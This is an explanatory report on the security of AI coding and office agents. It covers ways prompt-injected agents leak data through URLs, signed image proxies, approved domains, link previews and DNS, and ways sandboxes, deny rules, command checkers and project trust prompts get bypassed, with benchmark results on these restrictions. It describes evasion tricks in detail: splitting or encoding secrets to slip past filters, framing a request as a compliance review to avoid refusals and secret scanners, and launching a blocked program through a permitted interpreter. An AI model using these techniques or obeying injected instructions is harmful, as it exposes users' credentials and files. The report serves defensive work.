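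The October release added isolated environments called enclaves, which Rojas describes as a way to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. Enclaves address the kind of leak Noma demonstrated, although Rojas doesn't connect the two or report any tests of the enclaves.

These protections apply only to changes that go through the staged-write system. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. In its default strict mode, GitHub's compiler rejects direct write permissions for the agent, but a custom job that acts on the agent's output needs its own checks. If that job runs commands or publishes files that the agent proposes, a hijacked agent can use the job's permissions even if it has no write access itself.

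## How can data leak from an agent that cannot write?

An agent can send data out without changing anything, because a request to read a web page also sends a message to whoever runs the page. Security engineers treat protection against changes (integrity) and protection against leaks (confidentiality) as separate properties, and a preset can have one without the other. For example, a workspace-write agent with no network access can damage a project but can't upload it. If an agent can only read files and fetch pages, the code is safe from changes, but the agent can still send the whole project to an outsider. None of the three abilities that Willison describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) requires permission to write files.

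Data can leave by four main routes:

| Route | What sends the data | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent's fetch tool or a command it runs | Claude's fetch tool, July 2026 |
| Image or link in an answer | The user's browser, mail program or chat app | GitHub Copilot Chat, 2025 |
| Upload to a permitted service | A command the agent runs | Claude Cowork, January 2026 |
| Visible reply | The program that posts the agent's answer | GitLost, July 2026 |

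Taking away the agent's own network access doesn't close the second and fourth routes, because another program sends the data.

### Data inside a web address

A program that opens a web page sends the site the page's full address, which can include data. The address of a search page, for instance, often ends with the words the person searched for. An attacker can have a hijacked agent put a password in the same place and open the page, then read the password in the server's log. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the user may never notice, because the request can happen in the background.

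An agent limited to requests that only fetch things can still leak data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users who turn on internet access in the cloud version of Codex can restrict it to GET, the standard request for fetching a page, and two similar types. The restriction blocks ordinary uploads, but every GET request still includes an address, and the agent can put data in that address.

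*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how visible such leaks are. The researchers put a secret in an agent's input, then asked the agent to summarize web pages whose text or metadata contained hostile instructions. In 423 of 480 runs, at least one request reached the attacker's server. That rate shows little about current agents, because the researchers used one small, old model and a setup that favored the attacker. But in 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a person who checked only the summaries would have missed nearly all of them.

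In half the runs, the injected text contained instructions for the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each one separately. Some data got out in 77% of those runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. However, each request may then contain only a few ordinary-looking characters, which a filter that inspects one request at a time could miss.

A stronger defense is to stop the agent from making up addresses. Claude's fetch tool, for example, could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul exploited the permission to open links from fetched pages in July. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and text that persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the links. Claude opened only permitted addresses,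 but the order of its requests revealed the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations.

This leak can be measured in bits, as with quarantined readers. Each choice among 26 links, one per letter, sends log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so leaking an eight-letter name takes eight requests and sends about 38 bits. Anthropic stopped this leak by no longer letting the tool follow links it found on fetched pages. An agent with this restriction can't browse from one page to the next unless the user or a search supplies each address.

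OpenAI checks whether a web address was already public. A separate program crawls the web without access to anyone's conversations and records the addresses it finds. ChatGPT can automatically open an address that exactly matches a recorded one, because such an address is unlikely to contain a particular user's secrets. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different source or warns the user first. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the company's check for leaks as a backup for cases where the model doesn't refuse.

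The security researcher Johann Rehberger considers the check a significant improvement but not a complete fix. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger notes that anyone with a large website probably already has 36 indexed pages, enough to assign one to each letter and digit. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, so that an attacker would need an extra page for every repeated letter.

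### Images, links and replies

A chat program that displays an image from another site has to request it from that site. If a hijacked agent puts private text in the image's address, the user's browser sends the text to that site when it displays the answer. The agent doesn't need a network tool, or any tool at all if the private text is already in its input.

Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes a flaw of this kind in GitHub Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions about code. A company researcher found it in June 2025. The researcher hid instructions in the description of a pull request, in a type of comment that GitHub doesn't display. Copilot read the comment when another user asked about the pull request. It had that user's permissions, so it could also read the user's private repositories.

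GitHub had already taken precautions against leaks through images. Its pages allowed browsers to load images only from GitHub's own domains. A GitHub proxy called Camo fetched images hosted elsewhere, and each Camo address needed a signature that only GitHub could create. Copilot therefore couldn't produce a working Camo address with stolen text in it.

The researcher had GitHub sign a set of addresses in advance, one for each letter and symbol, each leading to an invisible image on the researcher's server. The hidden instructions told Copilot to display the images in the order that spelled out the private text. The user's browser contacted only GitHub, as the rules required, but as it loaded the images, Camo requested each one from the researcher's server, which recorded the order.

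In demonstrations, the researcher extracted the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project and had Copilot search a user's code for cloud keys. Legit Security rates the Copilot flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10. GitHub had fixed it by August 14, 2025, by turning off all images in Copilot Chat, so it no longer had to tell harmless images from harmful ones.

Willison describes a similar leak in Superhuman AI, an email assistant that could load images from a Google domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which stores data it receives in a GET request, so a hostile email could make the assistant copy other messages into an attacker's form. In May 2026, Willison reported a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain external images, and opening one could send the attacker download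 links for the user's files.

An ordinary link is safer than an image because the user normally has to click it. But chat apps such as Slack and Telegram automatically fetch link previews. The security company PromptArmor warns that a link in an agent's reply in these apps can therefore leak data as soon as the reply arrives.

An agent can leak data in a visible reply without making a hidden request, as GitLost showed when an agent's public comment exposed a private file. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a guide to an optional ChatGPT setting for people with sensitive data, advises administrators to consider who can see the result of each action an app can take. It rates actions visible only to trusted people as less risky than those an attacker might see. It also warns that a read-only app can still supply data that leaks by another route.

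### Claude Cowork and the approved domain

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. When it launched in January 2026, it ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It could access only its configuration folder and a folder the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine. A network filter blocked all but a short list of domains, which included Anthropic's because Cowork has to call Anthropic's servers to use the model.

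Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that exception. In the demonstration, a user gave Cowork a folder of confidential real estate files and a document found online. The document looked like a set of instructions for analyzing property, but it also contained an injection in tiny white text and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the injection and, without needing anyone's approval, used the key to upload a loan estimate to Anthropic's file storage service. The filter allowed the request because it went to an approved domain, and the file arrived in the attacker's account.

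PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration, but in another test got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. Both models are now old, and a newer one might refuse more often, but the filter would still have let the upload through whenever a model complied.

The route was still open when Cowork launched, although Anthropic had known about it for months. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger reported it on October 25, 2025, as a flaw in the tool Claude uses to run code. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as outside the scope of its security program, then acknowledged on October 30 that this had been a mistake. Rehberger had proposed letting Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

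Anthropic's eventual fix is similar. A proxy inside the virtual machine intercepts requests to Anthropic's servers and passes only those with the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects any request that uses an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because requests from Cowork look the same to the servers as requests from any other customer's program.

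Anthropic concluded that approving a domain is better understood as granting access to every function available there. Approving Anthropic's own domain let Cowork use the model but also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Restricting the type of request would not have helped, because a normal call to the model also sends data. Making the user's folder read-only, an option Cowork offers, would not have stopped the upload either, since Claude only had to read the file.

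### The phishing exercise

In the Cowork case, the file came from the attacker, so a filter on incoming documents might have caught the injection. Such a filter had no chance of catching the attack in Anthropic's internal phishing exercise of February 2026, in which Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The prompt, which reached the employee by email, also told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result shows only how reliable that one attack was.

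Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A quarantined reader would not have helped, because the main agent received the text directly from its user. An approval prompt would have gone to the person the researcher had deceived, and a search for the exact text of known secrets could have missed the encoded version.

Hiding the credentials file or blocking the outside address would have prevented the leak, whatever Claude or the employee believed. Doing both is safer, because an attacker might find a permitted service that accepts uploads, as in the Cowork case, or a secret in a file that the agent needs.

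The attack text became a hazard afterwards when Anthropic employees shared it on Slack to discuss it, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so that employees would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### What it costs to close the routes

An agent in a container without a network connection can't contact an outside server directly. It still has to reach its model, which it can do through a proxy outside the container. The agent also can't install a missing package or open a link in a bug report, so somebody has to supply such material in advance. The agent's answer can still leak data if the program that displays it loads outside images or link previews, so that program should block both.

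An agent that can reach a short list of approved sites can do more than one that can reach none. In a small test by Lan and colleagues, such a list blocked every leak to sites not on it, while more than half the attacks got past the strongest warning in the prompt.

Choosing which sites to allow takes work, however, and a convenient list can be long. OpenAI's preset for installing software has about 70 domains, including github.com and google.com, where an attacker can have an account. Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list in Google's Antigravity coding tool included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. OpenAI also points out that an approved site may redirect a request elsewhere, and that strict lists can produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

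Lists of allowed domains also go out of date. In September 2025, Levi and Noma Security reported that Salesforce's Agentforce agents could load images from a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered the domain and received customer data. Salesforce corrected its list and added a check on the links its agents produce. A year later, *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reported that customer records had been exposed through DNS, the system computers use to look up a site's numerical address. The name being looked up can contain stolen data, so a filter that checks only web connections may miss the leak.

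The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox checks the name of the site that a program asks for but doesn't decrypt the request, so Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name an approved site and reach a different one. A proxy that decrypts traffic can catch this, but the owner has to install its certificate in the agent's environment and make sure every program uses the proxy.

An agent can search cached copies of web pages without contacting the sites, so an attacker's server receives no request. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode limits browsing to these copies. The results may be out of date, and ChatGPT can't open a page that isn't cached. Users may have to supply missing pages themselves, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode and Deep Research, but it doesn't affect Codex's network access.

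Codex uses cached search by default, but other OpenAI products may not. OpenAI's *Web search* describes a search tool for developers' own agents that uses the live internet unless the developer chooses otherwise.

**Secrets outside the agent's environment.** A proxy can hold the agent's keys, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, so that a hijacked agent can use them but can't leak them. The developer has to build a separate tool for each service or let the proxy decrypt traffic. The proxy protects only credentials, so the agent can still leak other data. Claude uploaded the loan estimate even though Cowork's credentials were outside the virtual machine.

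An agent should have access only to the files its task needs, because it can't leak a file it has never been able to read, whichever route the attacker uses. Users of Claude Code's sandbox can narrow its broad default read access by blocking their home folder and then allowing the project folder. Claude Code's built-in file tools need separate permission rules.

A project folder's settings files can contain passwords, which an agent with read-only access can still read. Anthropic suggests copying only the necessary source files into the agent's environment. The program that restricts the agent to a folder must also check where shortcuts lead, since a shortcut inside the folder can point to a file outside it.

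Somebody has to decide which files to include, and a reviewer may miss the cause of a bug if the relevant file is left out. The choice is easiest for a public project, because a reviewer that receives only the bug report and the published code has no private files to leak.

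## Why do some agents labelled read-only turn out not to be?

In the GitLost and Cowork attacks, the agents' restrictions worked as designed, and the data left by a route the owner had allowed. Other read-only agents fail because their restrictions can be bypassed. The usual causes are a tool that runs outside the sandbox, a rule that covers only one way of reaching a file, a command that the harness classifies by its name, and project settings that the harness loads before the user agrees to trust the project.

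### A file reader outside the sandbox

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude in GitHub Actions jobs, where it can answer issues and review pull requests. In June 2026, Microsoft described a flaw that let a stranger expose a job's secrets through an issue, despite Anthropic's precautions to protect them.

A GitHub Actions job usually receives its secrets as environment variables, which are named values given to a program when it starts. Programs normally pass them to any program they start, so a shell command would receive the job's secrets too. When people without write access could trigger the job, the action removed the secrets from the environment of shell commands. It also supported running those commands in a Linux sandbox. A hijacked agent that looked for secrets through the shell would have found none.

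The file-reading tool, however, ran in Claude Code's main process, which was outside the sandbox and whose environment variables still included the Anthropic key needed to call the model. Linux exposes a running process's environment variables as a file, and the tool could read that file.

Microsoft's researchers tested the flaw in their own lab, using instructions that an attacker could have put in an issue. They presented the task as a compliance review and had Claude alter the key slightly before writing it out. Otherwise, Claude might have refused to reveal an obvious credential, and GitHub's secret scanner might have masked it. An attacker could have extracted the key only if the workflow let the agent fetch web pages, post comments or write to a public log. Anyone can check for this in a public repository by reading the workflow files.

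Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code version 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now always refuses to open certain sensitive system files. This blocks the method Microsoft found, but the tool still runs outside the sandbox, so the protection depends on whether Anthropic has blocked every sensitive file.

Leaving out the shell would not have prevented this leak, because a reviewer with only Read, Grep and Glob can still read files, which is how the key was exposed. In this workflow, the shell was better protected than the file reader.

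Other agents have the same gap. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that many of them sandbox only shell commands and rely on checks in the application for file editing, search and hooks. According to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation, Claude Code also runs web tools, hooks and local MCP servers outside the sandbox, and the hooks and local servers have the user's full access.

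Putting every tool behind the same boundary is safer. Anthropic describes several ways to do this by running the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine. But if the process holds a key, the key is inside the boundary too, and a file-reading tool may still be able to reach it. The owner also needs to keep the key outside, for example in a proxy like the one in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a design Microsoft recommends.

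### A rule that covers only one route to a file

According to the University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code, the agent can reach a user's files through its built-in file tools or through the shell and the programs it starts. Restricting one path may have no effect on the other.

A user who wants to keep a file of passwords away from Claude can add a permission rule that denies reading it, or block it in the sandbox settings. The table shows which attempts each choice stops, according to Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026.

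| How the agent tries to read the file | Deny rule, sandbox off | Deny rule, sandbox on | Sandbox block only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in file-reading tool | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Familiar shell command that names the file | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Script that opens the file itself | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Local MCP server with a file tool | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

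The deny rule with the sandbox on gives the best coverage because Claude Code also applies its file rules to the sandbox, but doesn't apply the sandbox's read blocks to the file tools.

Some deny rules have no effect. Claude Code accepts the rule `Grep(docs/**)`, but Anthropic says it never checks searches against it. To stop the Grep tool from searching the `docs` folder, the user has to write `Read(docs/**)` instead. A rule can also block the wrong folder because its path starts somewhere the user doesn't expect. In a user's personal settings, a rule for `/secrets/**` applies to a folder inside Claude's configuration folder, not to the project's `secrets` folder.

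An agent can also read a file under another name or through a program that needs to read it. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines how to hide part of a research program's source code from a coding agent that still has to compile it. A permitted build step can read the hidden file, and the version-control tool can print a copy from the project's history. The compiler may also have a mode that prints source code.

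The compiler is especially hard to restrict because it has to read the file. A sandbox rule that names the file can't let the agent compile it without also letting the agent print it. A written instruction could forbid only the printing, but a hijacked agent may ignore it. The owner could keep the file off the agent's machine and have a separate service compile it, but the service would also have to remove any source code from its error messages.

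### Commands that look harmless

A read-only shell is hard to build because a command's name doesn't show everything the command can do. Many programs for inspecting files can also write files or start other programs. A program that searches for files may have an option to delete what it finds, and a version-control tool may run scripts stored with the project.

The harness therefore has to interpret the whole command correctly. It receives the command as text, decides whether to allow it, and usually passes the text to a shell. The shell then expands wildcards and variables, and the program interprets the result by its own rules. The harness's interpretation of the command can be wrong at any of these steps.

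Claude Code has a built-in set of commands that it treats as read-only, and the exceptions show how much the harness has to know about each one. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, it asks the user when:

- a wildcard could match a file whose name the program would treat as an option for writing or running something;
- a command moves to another folder and then uses the version-control tool, which could run that folder's scripts;
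- a command that lists running programs could also print their environment variables;
- Claude Code can't fully parse the command, or the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

Each exception protects users only if Anthropic's programmers have thought of the case and coded it correctly. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes errors in how Claude Code parsed commands. These errors let attackers bypass its read-only check and run any code. Attackers first had to get text into Claude's input, which they can do if the agent reads public bug reports. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.93.

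Anthropic was still tightening these checks in November 2026. According to its November 9 release notes, copy and move commands called by their full path now get the same path checks as those called by name alone.

*ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that the checkers in all eight coding agents tested approved some commands that broke a read-only policy. Li proposes running exactly the form of the command that the checker approved, rather than passing the original text to a shell that interprets it again.

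A list of forbidden commands is no safer. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study in which most of 1,709 such lists from GitHub could be bypassed. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) cites another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles from 1975, that a system should deny access unless something specifically permits it. Coding agents often do the reverse by starting with the user's access to files, credentials and the network.

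Even if the harness interprets a command perfectly, it can't observe or control what the program does once it is running, as NVIDIA explains. For example, a reviewer might run the tests in a stranger's pull request. The command to run them may be on the approved list, but the stranger may have written the tests. They can open files, start other programs and try to connect to the internet, while the harness receives only the output.

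A sandbox can still limit what the tests do, because any program has to go through the operating system to open a file or make a network connection. A reviewer that has to run tests therefore needs a sandbox that blocks the network and allows writes only to disposable files.

For many reviews, the owner can leave out the shell. Before the agent starts, an ordinary program can compare two versions of the code and save the differences in a file. It can also run the tests on a separate machine that holds no secrets and save the results. The agent then only needs to read files, although an attacker who wrote the tests may have put a prompt injection in the results.

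### Code that runs before the user trusts a project

Coding agents let a project supply its own settings so that everyone working on it has the same tools and rules. Some of these settings name programs to run, so Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. But some versions acted on the folder's contents before asking.

Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a pull request, and the repository's settings include a hook written by an attacker. Claude Code read those settings at startup, so it ran the hook before the developer saw the trust prompt. In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder too early.

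Each time, the fix was essentially to make Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads and runs that part of the project's configuration. Anthropic recommends treating a newly opened project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

In these attacks, the harness itself ran the attacker's code before the model had read anything. The attacks therefore didn't need a prompt injection, and a model more resistant to injection would not have helped. A strict tool list would not have helped either, because it limits only what the model can request.

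Two public records describe versions of this flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) covers a fault in Claude Code's trust prompt that let a project's code run before the user accepted. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) covers Claude Code's check for the installed version of Yarn, a program for installing software packages. The project's Yarn settings could make this check run an attacker's code.

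A project could also loosen the agent's permissions. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code took the permission mode from the project's settings before it decided whether to show the trust prompt. A malicious project could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and the user would then start in that mode without ever seeing the prompt.

Fixing one action that an agent takes before the trust prompt can leave others in place. Nizry's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes how Claude Code ran a version-control command before the prompt, although the project's version-control settings could make that command start an attacker's program. Anthropic stopped the command from running before the prompt in version 2.0.34, but version 2.0.50 still ran five other version-control commands before it, and Nizry found a way to exploit one of them. Anthropic had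 fixed the remaining problems by December 16, 2025, in version 2.0.71. Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors, which are older, had already needed fixes for the same kind of flaw.

Claude Code now immediately applies a project's rules that deny an action or require a prompt, since they can only make the agent stricter, but it doesn't apply rules that allow actions until the user trusts the folder. Anthropic was still adding trust checks on October 30, 2026, when it changed one of Claude Code's review commands to check that the user trusts the folder before running the version-control tool.

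A trust prompt is a poor safeguard for automated jobs because Claude Code shows it only in interactive sessions. Anthropic tells users to decide what a project may run before they start an automated job on code they didn't write. Users can stop Claude Code from loading the project's settings, or turn off hooks for that run. Turning hooks off in their personal settings isn't enough, because the project's settings override those and can turn hooks back on.

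An interactive user who opens a stranger's project to find out whether it is safe can't yet know whether to trust it. Claude Code now lists the permissions the project would grant, which helps, but a hook may call a long script that the user would have to inspect separately. It is safer to start the reviewing agent from a folder the user controls and give it the stranger's project as files to read, without loading the project's configuration.

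### Approvals that turn off the sandbox

A sandbox can't limit a command that runs outside it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command must run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval can lead this process to run a command without the sandbox.

One possible cause is a feature meant for programs that don't work in the sandbox. When a command fails there, Claude can ask to run it again outside the sandbox. The session's permission mode determines how that request is handled, as it does for other risky commands. In bypass mode, the command runs without anyone's approval.

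An ordinary permission rule can also approve the second attempt. If the user has allowed a command to run without a prompt, Claude Code also lets it run outside the sandbox without one. The user may have approved the command to avoid repeated prompts, assuming the sandbox would still contain it.

Users can turn off these second attempts with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting. Commands on a separate exclusion list still run outside the sandbox, so users need to check that list too. If a broad entry covers a script in the project folder, a hijacked agent with write access can change the script and then run it with the user's full access.

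The first version of Claude Cowork had no such exception, because the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine and no outside process could exempt a command from the virtual machine's limits. But any failure during the virtual machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond and help the user fix the problem. The code that Claude runs stays inside, so Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal. Local MCP servers now also run outside, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

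Sandboxes have weaknesses too. For example, the owner may give sandboxed commands access to the control channel of Docker, a program that runs containers. Anthropic warns that this effectively gives those commands access to the whole computer. Many sandboxes also share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer they protect. A flaw in the kernel could let a program escape, so NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine with its own kernel.

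Attackers have studied these sandboxing mechanisms for longer than they have studied the command checkers and proxies that AI companies write for their agents. Anthropic reports that the standard isolation software in its products has been dependable. In the Cowork leak, the failure was in a proxy the company had written itself.

### Testing the limits in force

Two people can use the same preset and have different protection. On Windows, Claude Code can sandbox commands only if the user starts it inside WSL2, a Linux environment for Windows. Where the sandbox is available, it is off by default.

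Zhu and colleagues found that attacks could still succeed through tools or commands that a restriction didn't cover, and they call on developers to let users verify which settings are in force. Until developers do this, owners have to test the settings themselves. An owner can put a fake password in a file the agent should not be able to read, then try to reach it with the file tools, a shell command, a script and any connected MCP server. Owners can test writing and network access in the same way.

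The agent has to make these attempts itself. Anthropic notes that commands a user types directly into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so they don't test it. The test should also use the same computer and permission mode as the real work, and start the agent the same way, because a preset that passes in an interactive session may behave differently in an automated job.

Such tests find only the routes that somebody thinks to try. Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the GitHub Action from the outside for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the action's code and directing its search.

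Owners also need to repeat the tests after updates and whenever a project's settings change. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could override a user's personal setting that barred commands from running outside the sandbox.

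## How much do restrictions lower attack success, and what do they cost in completed work?

A restriction can stop many attacks even if it has gaps, and closing every gap may keep the agent from doing its job. Researchers can measure both effects by running the same task with a protection on and off, then checking separately whether the attack worked and whether the agent did what the user asked. Zhu and colleagues did this in HarnessSecurity-Bench for the protections built into six of the coding agents they had surveyed.

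### How the benchmark works

The six harnesses are Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, gptme and Qwen Code. All ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences between their results come mainly from the harness. The researchers divided 23 tasks among nine kinds of protection, with two to four tasks for each. They ran every combination of task, harness and setting ten times, each in a fresh container, for 2,500 trials in all.

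Each task begins with a legitimate request from the user. The attacker's text is placed where the agent will probably look while working, such as the project's documentation, a comment in the code or a tool's description. It usually presents the harmful action as a routine step. In one task, the user asks for a program that retries failed jobs. The project's documents list emptying the job queue as part of the repair and uploading a secret build token as a step before the release, but the agent can complete the task without doing either.

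After each trial, ordinary programs inspect the files, databases and network records. In the retry task, nine checks cover the user's requirements and five cover the attacker's goals. Utility is the share of the user-requirement checks that passed. Utility and the attack success rate both count checks rather than trials, so a utility of 70% doesn't mean that the agents finished 70% of the jobs.

| Setting | Tasks | Harnesses | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
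|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | 2 | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Network isolation | 2 | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 2 | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 2 | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restrictions | 4 | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| External-tool permissions | 3 | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust check | 4 | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
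| Injection filter | 2 | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Automatic approval | 2 | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |

The table covers only harnesses that the researchers could test with the protection on and off. Turning on automatic approval removes a safeguard, so "on" is the riskier setting in the last row. The results can't be used to rank the protections, because the researchers tested each one with its own set of tasks and attacks.

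### Why read-only mode cost so much work

With read-only mode on, successful attack checks fell from 10 of 120 to 1 of 120, and passed utility checks fell from 754 of 1,080 to 387. Zhu and colleagues found that 347 of the 367 lost utility checks required lasting changes, which a read-only agent isn't supposed to make. Those 347 losses match the drop in Takeaway Ordering, a building task. The only other task, Bike Dispatch Audit, lost far fewer checks. The results for network isolation show a similar split between the two tasks.

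| Protection | Work checked | Passed, off | Passed, on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | Building task | 494 of 600 | 147 of 600 |
| Read-only mode | Audit task | 260 of 480 | 240 of 480 |
| Network isolation | Steps that need the network | 163 of 180 | 2 of 180 |
| Network isolation | Code on the agent's own machine | 437 of 480 | 436 of 480 |

The 34-point drop in utility is a poor guide to what a reviewer would lose, because it includes building tasks, which a read-only agent can be expected to fail. The audit task is a better guide, and its pass rate fell only from 54.2% to 50.0%. GitHub Copilot passed 17 fewer audit checks in read-only mode, while Gemini CLI and gptme passed a few more.

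Read-only mode may also have worked differently across harnesses. In the building task, five of the harnesses each passed 20 of 100 checks with the mode on, presumably the ones that needed no edits. Gemini CLI passed 47, so its mode probably allowed some edits.

In a task that required Claude Code to install software packages from a public registry, network isolation stopped both the attack and the installation. Installing the packages would have triggered a hidden request that sent data to the attacker, but Claude Code couldn't download them with the network blocked, so the request never ran. Allowing access only to a list of approved sites that included the registry might have let the installation proceed and still stopped the leak.

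Some jobs need neither write access nor network access. In *MathlibPR* (2026), a benchmark based on proposed changes to a library of computer-checked mathematics, Codex and Claude Code judge each change using only tools for reading and searching. A preset without write tools does not limit an agent doing that job, although the agent may still need a shell to run the code.

### How firm the read-only result is

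The fall from 10 successful attack checks to 1 is probably not due to chance. If the mode made no difference, each of the 11 successes would be equally likely to occur with it on or off, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be 24/2,048, or about 1.2%. This calculation treats the checks as independent, but repeated trials of the same harness on the same task are not, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it would be if they were independent.

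The size of the benefit is much less certain. Even with read-only mode off, the agents seldom did what the attacker wanted, so the mode had little to prevent. Each harness also had only 20 attack checks per setting. No attack on Claude Code succeeded with the mode on, but a true success rate as high as 14% would still produce 20 failures out of 20 about one time in 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05).

The researchers tested only one model and did not revise their attacks after seeing how the restrictions affected them. Attackers who adapt have beaten most published defenses against injection. Adapting should help them less against a working ban on writes than against a filter, but it would help them find any gap in the ban. One attack succeeded in GitHub Copilot with read-only mode on, so that mode apparently had at least one gap.

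The read-only attacks were designed to make agents alter protected records. If a hijacked agent had written a false audit report but left the records unchanged, that would have counted as a successful defense.

### The same protection in different harnesses

Some of the averages combine very different results from individual products. With path restrictions on, attack success fell from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but only from 92.5% to 90.0% in Qwen Code, and it stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code. The attacks got agents to run helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. The results may differ because Codex's sandbox also restricts such programs, while a rule on the built-in file tools doesn't.

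Command allowlists cut attack success from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. In one trial, Qwen Code's allowlist blocked the agent from starting the attacker's program directly, but the agent later started it through a Python interpreter that the list permitted. That trial passed every check for both the user's task and the attack's success, so an owner who looked only at the finished work would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

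Attackers can easily reword a forbidden command, so the result for command denylists looks surprisingly good, but it depends on only one of the two tasks. All 100 successful attacks with the denylist off came from that task, and the attacks in the other task never worked. The denylist also happened to improve the legitimate work. Without it, some agents copied a signing key into their reports, which violated the user's requirements.

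Permissions for external tools worked well against attacks that needed a tool the agent didn't have. In two of the three tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to use a privileged tool, and with the permissions in place, attacks succeeded in 10 of 120 checks, down from 100. In the third, the attacker used false business records to get the agent to misuse a database tool it still had, and successes fell only from 196 to 185 of 240. Utility hardly changed in any of the three tasks because the agent's work didn't require the missing tools.

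In the automatic-approval test, a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agents' requests whenever automatic approval was off, so the results don't measure human approval. Removing this reviewer raised attack success in all six harnesses, including from 3.3% to 100% in Gemini CLI and from 81.7% to 96.7% in Codex. Utility on legitimate work changed less consistently, rising 44.6 points in Qwen Code and 2.3 in Gemini CLI but falling 0.8 in Claude Code.

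The project trust check stopped Gemini CLI from starting, which accounts for its entire loss of utility. The other four harnesses completed all the legitimate work, and attack success still fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. The injection filter was tested both on and off only in gptme, where it stopped two of 16 successful attack checks. It looked for explicit signs of injection, but these attacks resembled ordinary project instructions.

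### A read-only limit in business software

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss of completed work when agents for business applications were banned from writing data. LeanGuard is a program that checks each tool request against a set of rules before the tool runs. In this test, the rules let agents read public data and the customer's own records but not write anything.

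In tests on five small Qwen models (up to 27 billion parameters), restrictions lowered the success rate of indirect injections from 22.3% to 3.8% and of direct ones from 57.9% to 5.9%. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, but completion did not fall on the telecom tasks, which required no writing.

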